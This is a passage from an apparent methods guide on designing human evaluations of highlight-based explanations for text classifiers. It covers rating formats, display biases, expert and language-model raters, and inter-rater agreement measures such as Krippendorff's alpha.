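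The advantage of choices over ratings depends on the material. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared Likert ratings with a method in which workers pick the best and worst of several summaries. On one dataset, the reliability of the system scores, estimated by comparing two halves of the data, was 0.88 for best-worst choices and 0.46 for ratings. On another, it was 0.90 for choices and 0.93 for ratings. None of these studies used token highlights.

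Whether choosing saves time depends on the number of methods. Participants in the gesture study took about 25 seconds to choose between two videos and 31 seconds to rate both, although they could play the videos at the same time only when choosing. With n methods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three methods need three comparisons per text, five need ten, and ten need 45. The number of ratings grows only in proportion to n. Researchers can leave out some pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the missing comparisons, but the results then depend more on the assumption that the methods have a single order.

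Choices can also exaggerate small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, with average gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points. They still picked winners when they had to choose, but often changed their choice when the comparison was repeated. People may behave differently, but repeating some pairs with the sides swapped would show whether their choices are stable.

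Differences in length are more obvious when raters see two items together. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared a chatbot with a version of itself that could give shorter replies. The chatbot with longer replies won 73 to 85% of side-by-side comparisons, depending on the question and the design. When people judged each chatbot separately, its estimated win rate was 52 to 65%. However, ratings of whole conversations distinguished two chatbots of different sizes slightly better than side-by-side choices did. A longer or neater highlight could gain a similar advantage when shown side by side with another, and the result would not show whether raters valued the extra evidence or just noticed the extra colour.

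### When to use both

Choices alone are enough to find out which of two similar methods people prefer. Ratings are necessary to support a claim that highlights are good, or that they cover most of the evidence. Researchers who introduce a new explanation method usually want to show that it is better than an older one and good enough to use, so they should collect both choices and ratings.

Raters should score each highlight before they see its competitor. *SAM Audio* (2025), which evaluates a system for separating sounds, collected ratings and a choice on the same screen. This made the estimated differences between systems more precise than separate ratings did, but an output scored lower when it appeared beside a better one. Collecting both also took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a choice alone. Researchers studying highlights could collect all the ratings in one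 session and the choices in a later one, or use different raters for the two tasks.

Ratings and choices can also be combined into one scale. Zhao and colleagues used choices to put paintings in order, and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points on the scale. They turned the choices into scores from 1 to 5 in two ways. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 with the fixed points and 0.28 without them.

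If ratings and choices favour different methods, researchers should look at the pairs of highlights behind the disagreement before combining the two measures. Suppose raters give "wonderful" and "happy" a higher coverage score than "acting is", but choose "acting is" when they see both. They may have chosen it because an unbroken phrase looks tidier. Researchers could test this by showing both highlights again as plain lists of words.

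## How the display and the choice of raters change the scores

Raters judge a highlight as they perceive it, which can differ from what the explanation method produced. The display can make a word look more important than its attribution score warrants. Two people can also give the same display different scores because only one of them knows the subject.

### Reading importance from shading

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people interpret word shading correctly. Fifty crowd workers were shown 150 short review sentences in which a deeper red stood for a higher attribution score. The workers thought the shading explained a sentiment classifier. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one random word in each sentence was to the model.

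The researchers assigned the scores at random, separately for each worker. The shading was therefore unrelated to a word's length or meaning, and neither should have affected the ratings if workers relied on the shading alone.

Schuff and colleagues analysed the 7,500 ratings with an ordinal mixed-effects model like the one described earlier, but with curves in place of single effects. Shading mattered most by far. Its test statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, was 729, while the other significant factors had values between 1.6 and 4.4. Workers broadly understood the display, but several irrelevant factors also shifted their answers:

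- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell.
- Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than neutral ones.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- A word received a lower rating when other words in the sentence had darker shading.
- Ratings rose steadily over the 150 sentences.

A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain part of the length effect. The effect of sentiment suggests that workers partly reported which words they themselves found important. One worker rated a red full stop 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

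The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, then with 60 new workers and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which factors had a significant effect.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
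| How far into the study the sentence came | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shading in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |

Only word length had an effect in all three studies. With so many factors tested, some effects that appeared only once could be due to chance, although capital letters and grammatical role had an effect again in the follow-up described below.

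The third study also compared ordinary shading with two alternatives. In the first, the researchers used the model fitted to the first study's ratings to predict which words would look too important or not important enough, then lightened or darkened those words. This removed the drift in ratings over time but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. The second used a small bar of equal width for each word, which removed the word-length bias. Most of the other biases remained under both alternatives. Raters gave lower scores overall with bars and higher scores with corrected shading, so scores from different displays are not comparable.

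### The influence of neighbouring words

A word's neighbours also affect how important it looks. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same question with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. In the first experiment, 64 crowd workers saw random scores, and in the second, 36 saw SHAP scores.

With random scores, the effect of a neighbouring word's shading depended on whether the two words were part of the same phrase. In "New York", dark shading on "New" tended to raise the rating of "York" if "York" had medium shading. When the neighbour was not part of the same phrase, its dark shading tended to lower the rated word's rating. Within a phrase, the shading of the word to the right had no significant effect with random scores, but with SHAP scores it raised or lowered the rating, depending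 on the rated word's own shading. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this difference arises because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related.

These effects are small compared with the effect of the word's own shading, which had a test statistic of 581 in the random-score experiment. The test statistics for the three significant neighbour effects were between 0.5 and 1.5, and two of these effects only just reached significance (p = 0.038 and 0.049). On the statistical model's underlying scale, where one unit isn't the same as one rating point, the effect of a left neighbour varied by about one unit within phrases and 0.6 outside them.

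The experiments also reproduced the effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and time. Jacovi and colleagues did not test a remedy for the neighbour effects, but they question whether explanations should keep showing importance word by word.

In both papers, raters judged how important a word was to the model, not whether a highlight was reasonable or complete. Both also used graded shading, whereas many highlights use a single colour. The biases could be weaker or stronger when raters judge reasonableness. However, raters who let their own opinions influence their answers about the model are unlikely to ignore how the page looks when asked for those opinions.

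### Choosing a display

Researchers who only want to know whether the right tokens are highlighted should mark them all in the same colour. With graded shading, raters also have to judge whether the strengths look right, and they may give one score for both. Some workers in Schuff and colleagues' study also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. With the invented scores given earlier for the Odeon review, "acting" (0.05) would be so pale beside "wonderful" (0.31) that only some raters would count it as highlighted.

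If the strengths of the highlights matter, the colour scale should be the same for every text, with a legend that shows its two ends. Jacovi and colleagues scaled their SHAP values by the largest value in the whole dataset. Scaling each text by its own largest value would give every text a dark red word, even if all its scores were tiny. Bars may suit short texts because they have a visible top and bottom and do not make long words stand out more, but they would take up a lot of space in a long article.

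Classifiers often split words into pieces, and a display that colours only one piece of a word looks like an error. Researchers should therefore combine the pieces and report the rule they used, because it can change what is highlighted. Suppose "Odeon" has two pieces, with scores of 0.20 and 0.09. The word's score is 0.29 if researchers add the two, 0.20 if they take the larger and 0.145 if they average them. With a threshold of 0.15, only the first two rules highlight "Odeon". Adding the scores also favours words with many pieces. For phrases such as "New York", marking either the whole phrase or none of it would avoid the question of how one half affects the other, but raters would then be judging phrases that the explanation method did not select.

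Raters need to see the predicted label, since they can't judge whether words support a label they don't know. The classifier's confidence is best left out unless the study is about how people use confidence figures. Seeing a probability of 0.94 next to "positive" may convince some raters that the label is right, but it doesn't help them judge which words support it. If raters are supposed to guess the label from the highlight, they should see neither the label nor the confidence.

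Practice items help raters learn the range of highlights before their scores count. Schuff and colleagues left them out to observe learning, and suggest that workers rated cautiously at first to leave room for more extreme cases. The German ratings levelled off after about half the sentences, but the English ones were still rising at the end, so a few practice items probably won't remove the drift. Each rater should also see the texts in a different random order, with highlights from all methods mixed together, so that no method benefits from appearing late.

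### Crowd workers, developers and experts

The right raters depend on who will use the highlights. Crowd workers are suitable for film reviews. Model developers know that classifiers rely on odd features, so they may suspect a shortcut when they see "Odeon" highlighted, while a crowd worker sees only a mistake. This knowledge is useful for debugging, but it could make developers generous towards highlights that do not support the label. Developers may know no more than crowd workers about law or medicine. Texts on these subjects need domain experts, who are expensive, so studies often have only one or two.

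In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked legal experts to assess highlights for a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The classifier, based on a language model trained on legal texts, had an F1 score of 0.77. The highlights came from two methods mentioned earlier, MaRC and ISR. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when shown alone and weakens it when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods and highlight lengths on each text and keeps the combination whose highlights change the prediction most when removed.

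Four legal experts wrote the rating guidelines and revised them after trials on twelve decisions, but one person, Expert B, made all the judgements in the main study. Expert B assessed ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Each case had three sets of passages, one from each of the two methods and one that another lawyer, Expert A, had marked, making 30 sets in all.

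Expert B saw only the extracted passages. For each set, the expert judged whether the passages together supported the conclusion that there was a violation, and whether they were sufficient to infer one without more information.

The table compares the answers with the automatic scores. Namazov and colleagues reversed sufficiency so that higher is better and adjusted both measurements for the classifier's response to an empty text.

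| | Random | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency for the classifier | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Deletion comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Classifier's F1 score from the passages alone | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cases that failed both of Expert B's questions | Not rated | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the best sufficiency and deletion comprehensiveness of the methods tested, but Expert B rejected most of its highlights on both questions. Not all of MaRC's automatic scores were good either, since the classifier was not much more accurate when given only MaRC's passages than when given random ones.

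Expert B mainly complained that the passages made no sense. ISR produced fragments such as "stated that, based" and pieces of dates. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long stretches of text, totaling 3,959 tokens in 91 passages. MaRC selected 5,183 tokens in 168 passages. Namazov and colleagues describe the human selections as far more sufficient.

The display probably made the gap larger. The machine's passages appeared in lower case with placeholders for apostrophes and quotation marks, while Expert A's had normal spelling and punctuation, so Expert B could easily tell them apart. Some of the machine's fragments might also have made sense within the full text.

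But an earlier round of rating suggests that the display is not the whole explanation. Several experts judged individual passages from five other cases and could consult the surrounding text. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 gave any support to the conclusion. With one final judge and ten cases, the study cannot show how often lawyers in general would reject such highlights, or that MaRC is better than ISR. Still, it gives good reason not to substitute automatic scores for lawyers' judgments.

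### Predicting a clinician's ratings

Each legal decision took an expert about an hour to assess, and the assessments cost thousands of euros in total. Reusing old expert ratings for new highlights could save that time and money. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tried this in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, for classifiers that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They had built a simple linear model that imitates a neural network called DR-CAML and wanted to know whether the linear model's explanations would convince a doctor.

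For an earlier study, a clinician read four 14-token extracts for each of 100 summaries and rated how informative they were about a given code. Wood-Doughty and colleagues obtained these ratings, but the record of which model had produced each extract was missing, and the ratings did not cover their new model. They therefore trained a classifier to predict, from an extract and the code's description, whether the clinician would have called the extract informative.

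This substitute was right 67.2% of the time when it was given the clinician's ratings of other extracts from the same summary, and 60.6% of the time without them. The clinician had rated 42% of the extracts as informative, so always predicting "not informative" would be right about 58% of the time.

When the researchers set the classifier to accept 42% of all extracts, it accepted 65 of the linear model's 99 extracts and 48 of DR-CAML's. The difference was significant (p < 0.01), but the test treated the predicted ratings as if the clinician had given them. When the researchers instead drew ratings at random according to the classifier's probabilities, the 95% intervals were 39 to 59 for the linear model and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML, which overlap considerably. The linear model's original 65 is outside its own interval because the probabilities were poorly calibrated and seldom far from 0.5.

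Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that their explanations are at least as plausible as DR-CAML's, and they call for new ratings to confirm this. Their cautious conclusion still depends on a classifier that only weakly imitates one clinician's ratings. The classifier may have learned that extracts are informative when their words resemble the code's description. If so, it would give high scores to any method that finds such words.

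### Language models as raters

A large language model can rate highlights without training on old ratings. Namazov and colleagues had three open-weight models judge the same 30 sets of passages as Expert B, first without examples and then with Expert B's answers for four other cases. The table shows each model's agreement with Expert B, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Model | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, four examples | Support, no examples | Support, four examples |
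|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Even the best result, 0.40, has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. In one version with examples, Mixtral's and Gemma's sufficiency ratings agreed with each other at 0.87 but with Expert B's at only about 0.2, so agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people.

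The support results are also hard to interpret because the models' prompt defined support as a connection between the legal article and the facts of the case, while Expert B judged whether the passages supported a violation. A passage about a family dispute could easily show such a connection without supporting a violation.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do well on some rating tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, using three prompts and four scales. Across all the setups, the gap between the average model and human ratings was only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, although it reached 0.76 in the worst setup. Changing the scale alone could shift a model's average by up to 0.93 points. The largest problems came from rating toxicity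 on a scale from −3 to 3, where the models may have read 0 as "neutral" instead of the middle of the scale.

Which model did best also depended on the prompt and scale. For toxicity, one model ranked first in four of the twelve combinations and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, compared 16 scales on sentiment, toxicity and political leaning. Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by about a tenth of the range on average, or 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of these shifts would cancel out in an average over many texts. When the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high, about 20% of texts moved to a different category. A detailed rubric made almost no difference. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's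 study, detailed prompts improved agreement with people on toxicity, so a prompt can bring ratings closer to human ones without making them stable across scales.

Toxicity was the most sensitive of the three, with 29 to 40% of texts changing category. Jo and colleagues note that it runs from absent to strong and has no opposite, which makes negative numbers confusing. Coverage also runs from none to all, so a model that rates it should use a scale without negative numbers. It is less clear how many points the scale should have. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the highest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly better results with finer scales.

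None of these three studies involved highlights. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did have models rate explanations, including some from LIME, but for a classifier of iris flowers. They concluded that the models were not ready to replace human judges. Using models as raters is also limited because some of the rating statements, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process", have a clear meaning for a person with a decision to make but not for a model.

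### When a model's ranking is enough

A researcher who only wants to know which explanation method is better doesn't need a model to reproduce human scores exactly. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe when the order will be right. Let h₁ and h₂ be the average human scores for two methods, and e₁ and e₂ the amounts by which the model's averages differ from them. The model is certain to rank the methods correctly if

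|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

Suppose people rate integrated gradients 3.9 and LIME 3.5. A model that rates them 0.6 and 0.5 too high gives 4.5 and 4.0, which preserves the order. If it instead rates them 0.5 and 1.1 too high, it gives 4.4 and 4.6, which puts LIME first. Such errors can reverse the order more easily when the human ratings are closer together.

Kenny and colleagues replaced the participants with 14 models in adaptations of five earlier studies of explanations. In one of these studies, healthcare professionals had used three types of explanation to improve a classifier's training data, and some differences between the types were small. Twelve of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but the evidence for a positive correlation was clear for only five. The argument also depends on the explanations being of clearly different kinds, whereas studies of highlights often compare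 methods that choose many of the same tokens.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a task in which people judged the accuracy of news headlines. LLMs could recover the existence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size or how it varied between groups.

### Validating a model against people

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis which found that fewer than 8% of text-generation papers that use a language model as a judge explicitly validate it against human judgement. One way to validate it is the alternative annotator test. The test leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater does, allowing for the model's lower cost. The model's winning rate is the share of raters it matches or beats.

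*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used this test with three graduate students and 100 items. For each item, raters matched a description to one of three sets of texts. The model had a winning rate of 1, which supports using it for that task but does not qualify it to rate the coverage of highlights.

The validation sample for highlights should use the same question, label and scale as the main study, and its raters should come from the group that will use the explanations. It should include highlights from every method under comparison, random highlights, human highlights, and texts with wrong labels. Researchers should choose the prompt on separate texts, because otherwise they may choose wording that fits only the validation sample. They should then report how well the model agrees with people on individual highlights and whether it ranks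 the methods in the same order. They should repeat the ratings with at least one other scale, and repeat the validation if they change the model or prompt.

Even a model that qualifies as a substitute for human raters may be unable to test how the display affects scores. Kenny and colleagues gave the models attribution scores as written numbers, so visual effects, such as the larger coloured area of a long word, could not influence the ratings. A study of shading, bars or practice items still needs people to look at the page.

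## How far raters agree and what disagreement means

Raters in a highlighting study can agree on a text's label, on which tokens to mark as evidence, or on how to score a highlight they all see. Suppose two readers both call the Odeon review positive, but one marks only "wonderful" and the other only "happy". Each might still give a 5 for reasonableness to highlight A, which marks both words.

People can also mark similar words but choose different labels. Muscato and colleagues describe a post that insults people who support immigration and Islamic refugees. Two annotators called it hate speech and a third called it offensive, but all three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". High agreement on labels is therefore weak evidence that raters will agree on highlights.

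### Krippendorff's alpha

The percentage of matching answers is hard to interpret, because raters sometimes match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they disagree as much as chance predicts. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives versions for different kinds of answers. The interval version treats the steps of a scale as equal and measures disagreement between two ratings as their squared difference. Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of ratings of the same text. Expected disagreement, the amount chance predicts, is the average over all pairs of ratings in the study, whichever texts they belong to.

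Suppose two raters score four highlights (5,4), (4,4), (2,3) and (5,5). The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the observed disagreement is 0.5. The eight ratings form 28 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 64, so the expected disagreement is 64/28 = 2.29. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/2.29 = 0.78.

Now suppose the scores are (5,5), (5,4), (5,5) and (4,5). The observed disagreement is still 0.5. But six of the eight ratings are 5s and the other two are 4s, so only 12 of the 28 possible pairs of ratings differ, each by one point. The expected disagreement is 12/28 = 0.429, and alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.429 = −0.17.

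In both cases the raters gave the same score half the time and never differed by more than a point. In the second case they agreed that all four highlights were good, but alpha depends on whether they agreed about which were slightly worse, and they didn't. Krippendorff attributes negative values of alpha to systematic disagreement or sampling error. With only four texts, sampling error is enough to explain the negative value here.

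If both raters in the second case also gave a fifth, bad highlight a 1, alpha would rise from −0.17 to about 0.93, although they would agree no better about the original four. Random highlights, which a study needs as controls, can raise alpha in the same way. Researchers should therefore also calculate alpha for each explanation method's highlights without the controls.

### The ordinal version and what to report with it

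Likert ratings are ordinal, so the ordinal version of alpha is usually the right one. It defines the distance between two scores as the number of ratings that fall between them plus half the ratings at each of the two scores. The first set of scores above contains three 5s, three 4s, one 3 and one 2, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 3 and the distance between 2 and 3 is 1. Alpha squares these distances, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

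For that set, the ordinal alpha is 0.77, almost the same as the interval version. The nominal version, which treats every mismatch as equally serious, gives only 0.36. It suits labels and marked or unmarked tokens, but on a Likert scale it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's example, with four observers and some missing values, gives 0.74 for nominal, 0.82 for ordinal and 0.85 for interval. Researchers should report which version they used, especially since some software applies squared differences to ordinal ratings by default.

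Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits can mislead when nearly all the ratings are the same. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained raters score more than 5,000 language model answers, rather than highlights. All three gave the same conciseness score 88% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15. Their completeness scores matched less often (67%), but alpha was higher, at 0.47. The researchers attribute such low alphas to skewed ratings.

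The low alpha is still informative despite the skew. On a subset of 210 answers, the conciseness ratings correlated at only 0.12 with those of a more experienced team, compared with 0.47 for completeness. A narrow range of scores also lowers correlations, but either way these ratings are poor evidence of which answers were more concise than others, though much better evidence that most were concise. To judge which conclusions the ratings support, readers need the raw agreement and the number of ratings at each score as well as alpha. For a five-point scale, the share of ratings within one point of each other is also useful.

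Raw agreement alone is just as misleading for marked tokens, because most tokens in a text are unmarked. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agreed on six of ten yes-or-no items. One of the two options made up 14 of their 20 answers, so they would have matched often by chance, and alpha was only 0.095.

### Agreement about hate speech

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of about 20,000 English posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers had tried out 621 workers and kept 253, but 919 posts still received three different labels.

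Muscato and colleagues (May 2026) report an alpha of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked tokens. Mathew and colleagues had earlier reported 0.46, apparently for the labels. Both label figures are well below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Mathew and colleagues collected markings only for posts that most annotators had called hateful or offensive. They asked two or three people per post, not always those who had labelled it, to mark words that could justify the final label. The majority vote had thus settled the label before anyone marked a word, so the figures 0.42 and 0.49 do not show that people agree more about the evidence than about the label.

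In HateBRXplain, a similar collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, agreement was higher on labels (0.75) than on tokens (0.62). Two experts annotated each comment, and for the label they only had to decide whether it was offensive. Muscato and colleagues also measured the overlap between annotators' markings as intersection-over-union. It was apparently 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for HateBRXplain, although the paper mistakenly labels both figures HateBRXplain.

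These figures concern people who marked words themselves. In Muscato and colleagues' rating study, the five raters instead scored explanations for 40 posts, also from HateXplain. The raters differed in age, gender and nationality. Besides plausibility and complexity (how clear and helpful the explanation was), they scored faithfulness from 1 to 5 by judging whether the highlighted words had probably influenced the classifier, although they could not observe that influence.

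The researchers call the agreement low but give no coefficient for the ratings. The table lists the faithfulness and complexity scores for the two posts mentioned earlier, which the researchers chose as examples of high and low agreement.

| Item | High-agreement post | Low-agreement post |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Faithfulness | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 |
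| Complexity | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 |

For plausibility, the average squared difference between two raters was 0.4 on the high-agreement post and 3.4 on the low-agreement post. If raters chose scores at random, this difference would average 4. These two posts are extremes, so they do not show how far the raters agreed on the other 38. The study deliberately mixed good and bad highlights, so the scores should have covered most of the scale, and alpha would have been informative.

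The high-agreement post used openly abusive language about Muslims. Raters liked its highlight, which included "extremists", "dog" and "terrorist", even though it also marked "if", "do" and "who". The low-agreement post was the sarcastic one saying that girls who joined the Boy Scouts could "bring them sandwiches like real women". Its highlight included "bring", "real" and "women" but not "girls" or "sandwiches".

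Muscato and colleagues attribute the disagreement to implicit language that is open to interpretation. Another possible cause is that the word "sandwiches", on which the joke depends, was not marked. Some raters may have scored the marked words while others lowered their scores for the omission, since the two-part plausibility item allowed both.

### Sentiment, grammar and inference

Raters agree more on marked tokens when the evidence is a few obvious words. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for film review sentences and 0.64 for ungrammatical sentences.

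| Task | Annotators per text | Alpha for labels | Alpha for marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, English | 3 for labels, 2 or 3 for tokens | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Offensive comments, Portuguese | 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | Not reported | 0.84 |
| Grammar | 2 | Not reported | 0.64 |

The agreement figures for sentiment and grammar may be too high. The main text of Mihaila's paper describes two people annotating the sentences independently, but the appendix describes them checking highlights that a language model had produced. Two people who start from the same highlights will probably agree more than two who start from unmarked text. The grammar figure also comes from only 51 sentences.

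In natural language inference, people can agree on a label, and even on the marked words, for different reasons. *LITEX* (2025) examined 1,002 sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset, each with one label and three written explanations with highlights. An annotator sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as differences in word meaning or knowledge of the world, and 613 pairs (61.2%) had explanations of more than one type.

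In one example, two people both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to show that two sentences contradict each other. One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Their highlights would count as perfect agreement on a measure of overlap. Another pair of explanations gave essentially the same reason with different highlights.

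The 61.2% depends partly on how finely the eight types divide people's reasoning. Two annotators applied the types consistently to a separate sample (kappa = 0.862), but this measures agreement on the type of explanation, not on which words to highlight.

### How readers and retrained classifiers vary

In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) compared variation among people with variation among classifiers. They asked readers to decide whether short French newspaper excerpts were news or opinion, then to highlight the words behind their decision, using three colours to mark them as slightly important, important or very important.

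First, 26 journalism students read 60 excerpts and were unanimous on only 16. The researchers chose ten of the unanimous excerpts, five from each category, and recruited 16 more readers. They also trained the same French language model 100 times on the same 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed and therefore the order of the articles. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each word contributed to each classifier's prediction.

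The similarity score for a set of explanations is the average correlation between each explanation and the mean of all the others. This gives higher numbers than comparing two explanations at a time, because averaging removes much of the individual variation. If pairs of explanations typically correlate at 0.25, each explanation will correlate at about 0.5 with the mean of a large group. The scores are therefore not comparable with alpha.

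Readers who chose the same label often differed over which words were important, and so did the explanations from classifiers that gave the same label. When all the words were counted, the classifiers were often more alike than the readers. Counting only the most important word in each explanation lowered the similarity for both groups, but much more for the classifiers, which left the readers in closer agreement.

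Readers' highlights were somewhat more alike for opinion pieces than for news, perhaps because opinion pieces contain obvious signs of the writer's attitude. The classifiers' explanations were more alike for news. As more words were counted, their similarity levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion pieces.

People and classifiers also relied on different evidence. In one opinion piece, readers marked verbs that express a judgement, such as the French for "mock" and "worry", while the classifiers gave most weight to connecting words such as "when", "however" and "because". All 42 readers labelled another piece as opinion, but 57 of the 100 classifiers labelled it as news. The most important words for those 57 hardly overlapped with those for the other 43.

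The classifiers' explanations matched the human ones more closely when the researchers reduced the classifiers' scores to the four levels that readers had used (three colours and no highlight). But the researchers warn that grouping scores creates ties, which can raise correlations without making the reasoning more similar.

The variation between classifiers limits what agreement among raters can show. Five raters might all give a highlight a 5, but the same classifier trained with another seed could assign the same label and produce a highlight they would all reject. To evaluate an explanation method rather than one trained classifier, researchers should collect ratings for highlights from several training runs. It is less certain that the 100 classifiers used different evidence, because Bogaert and colleagues assume that their explanation method is reasonably faithful.

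### Error or legitimate difference

Researchers can treat disagreement as error, which better training and instructions should remove, or as legitimate difference, which they should preserve.

Some disagreement is certainly due to error. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 HateXplain posts that a classifier had apparently mislabelled. Two researchers experienced in hate speech detection judged 335 of the human labels (56.1%) problematic. For example, some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about particular groups.

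However, the reviewers looked only at posts where the classifier and the human label disagreed. A fair test would have mixed in posts where the two agreed, without telling the reviewers which were which. Some of the problems concerned the boundary between offensive language and hate speech, where careful people can disagree.

Muscato and colleagues see variation in labels and markings as a meaningful reflection of different perspectives. They argue that a majority vote can override the judgements of the people best able to recognise subtle abuse. They acknowledge that some variation comes from annotation errors, unreliable annotators or task design.

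A rater who gave the highlight on the Boy Scouts post a 1 may have thought it missed the point of the joke, or may have misread the scale. The five scores alone are not enough to tell which, but three further checks can help.

| Check | Result if the disagreement is mostly error | Result if it is mostly legitimate difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same people rate the same highlights again | Their scores change | Their scores stay much the same |
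| Other raters receive clearer instructions | Disagreement falls | Disagreement remains |
| Researchers compare groups of raters across many texts | No stable pattern appears | The same people keep taking the same side |

**Repeat ratings.** Suppose the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same highlight is 1.6, and the average squared difference between one rater's first and second scores for it is 0.4. If each rater has a settled opinion plus some random error, the error accounts for a quarter of the 1.6, and settled differences between raters account for the rest.

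At least part of the disagreement between the two Estonian annotators was unstable, since they changed their scores most on the texts they had disagreed about. But stable scores do not prove that a difference is legitimate. A rater who mistakenly thinks 1 is the best score, or who is too strict, will score the same way both times.

If raters disagree about the coverage of highlight A only because some expect it to include "thin", a clearer instruction to consider only evidence for the label shown should end the disagreement.

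*X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, gave its annotators extra guidance sessions and then had them mark the tokens again, after which agreement rose. The annotators may have corrected mistakes, but they may also have learned to mark what the researchers expected. A better test would give the old and new instructions to separate, randomly chosen groups. The new instructions should clarify the question without giving raters the answer. Telling raters that every joke about women's roles is hateful would increase agreement on the Boy Scouts post, but only because the researchers had decided for them.

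Legitimate differences between raters should recur across texts. If some raters consistently accept highlights of implied insults and others accept only highlights of explicit insults, they probably have different standards of evidence. Researchers can define groups in advance, by profession for example, or find them using half of the texts and check whether they reappear in the other half. They should first adjust for each rater's leniency, or the groups may only separate generous raters from strict ones. Muscato and colleagues used five raters from varied backgrounds, which is too few for this check.

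The labels in the Louvain study may reflect such a group difference. Six readers called one of the news excerpts opinion. The researchers had chosen only excerpts on which the 26 journalism students were unanimous, so all six must have been among the 16 later recruits, who had other occupations. Journalism students may recognise news by conventions that other readers do not know. But because the excerpt was chosen for the students' agreement, a new group of journalism students might have been less unanimous.

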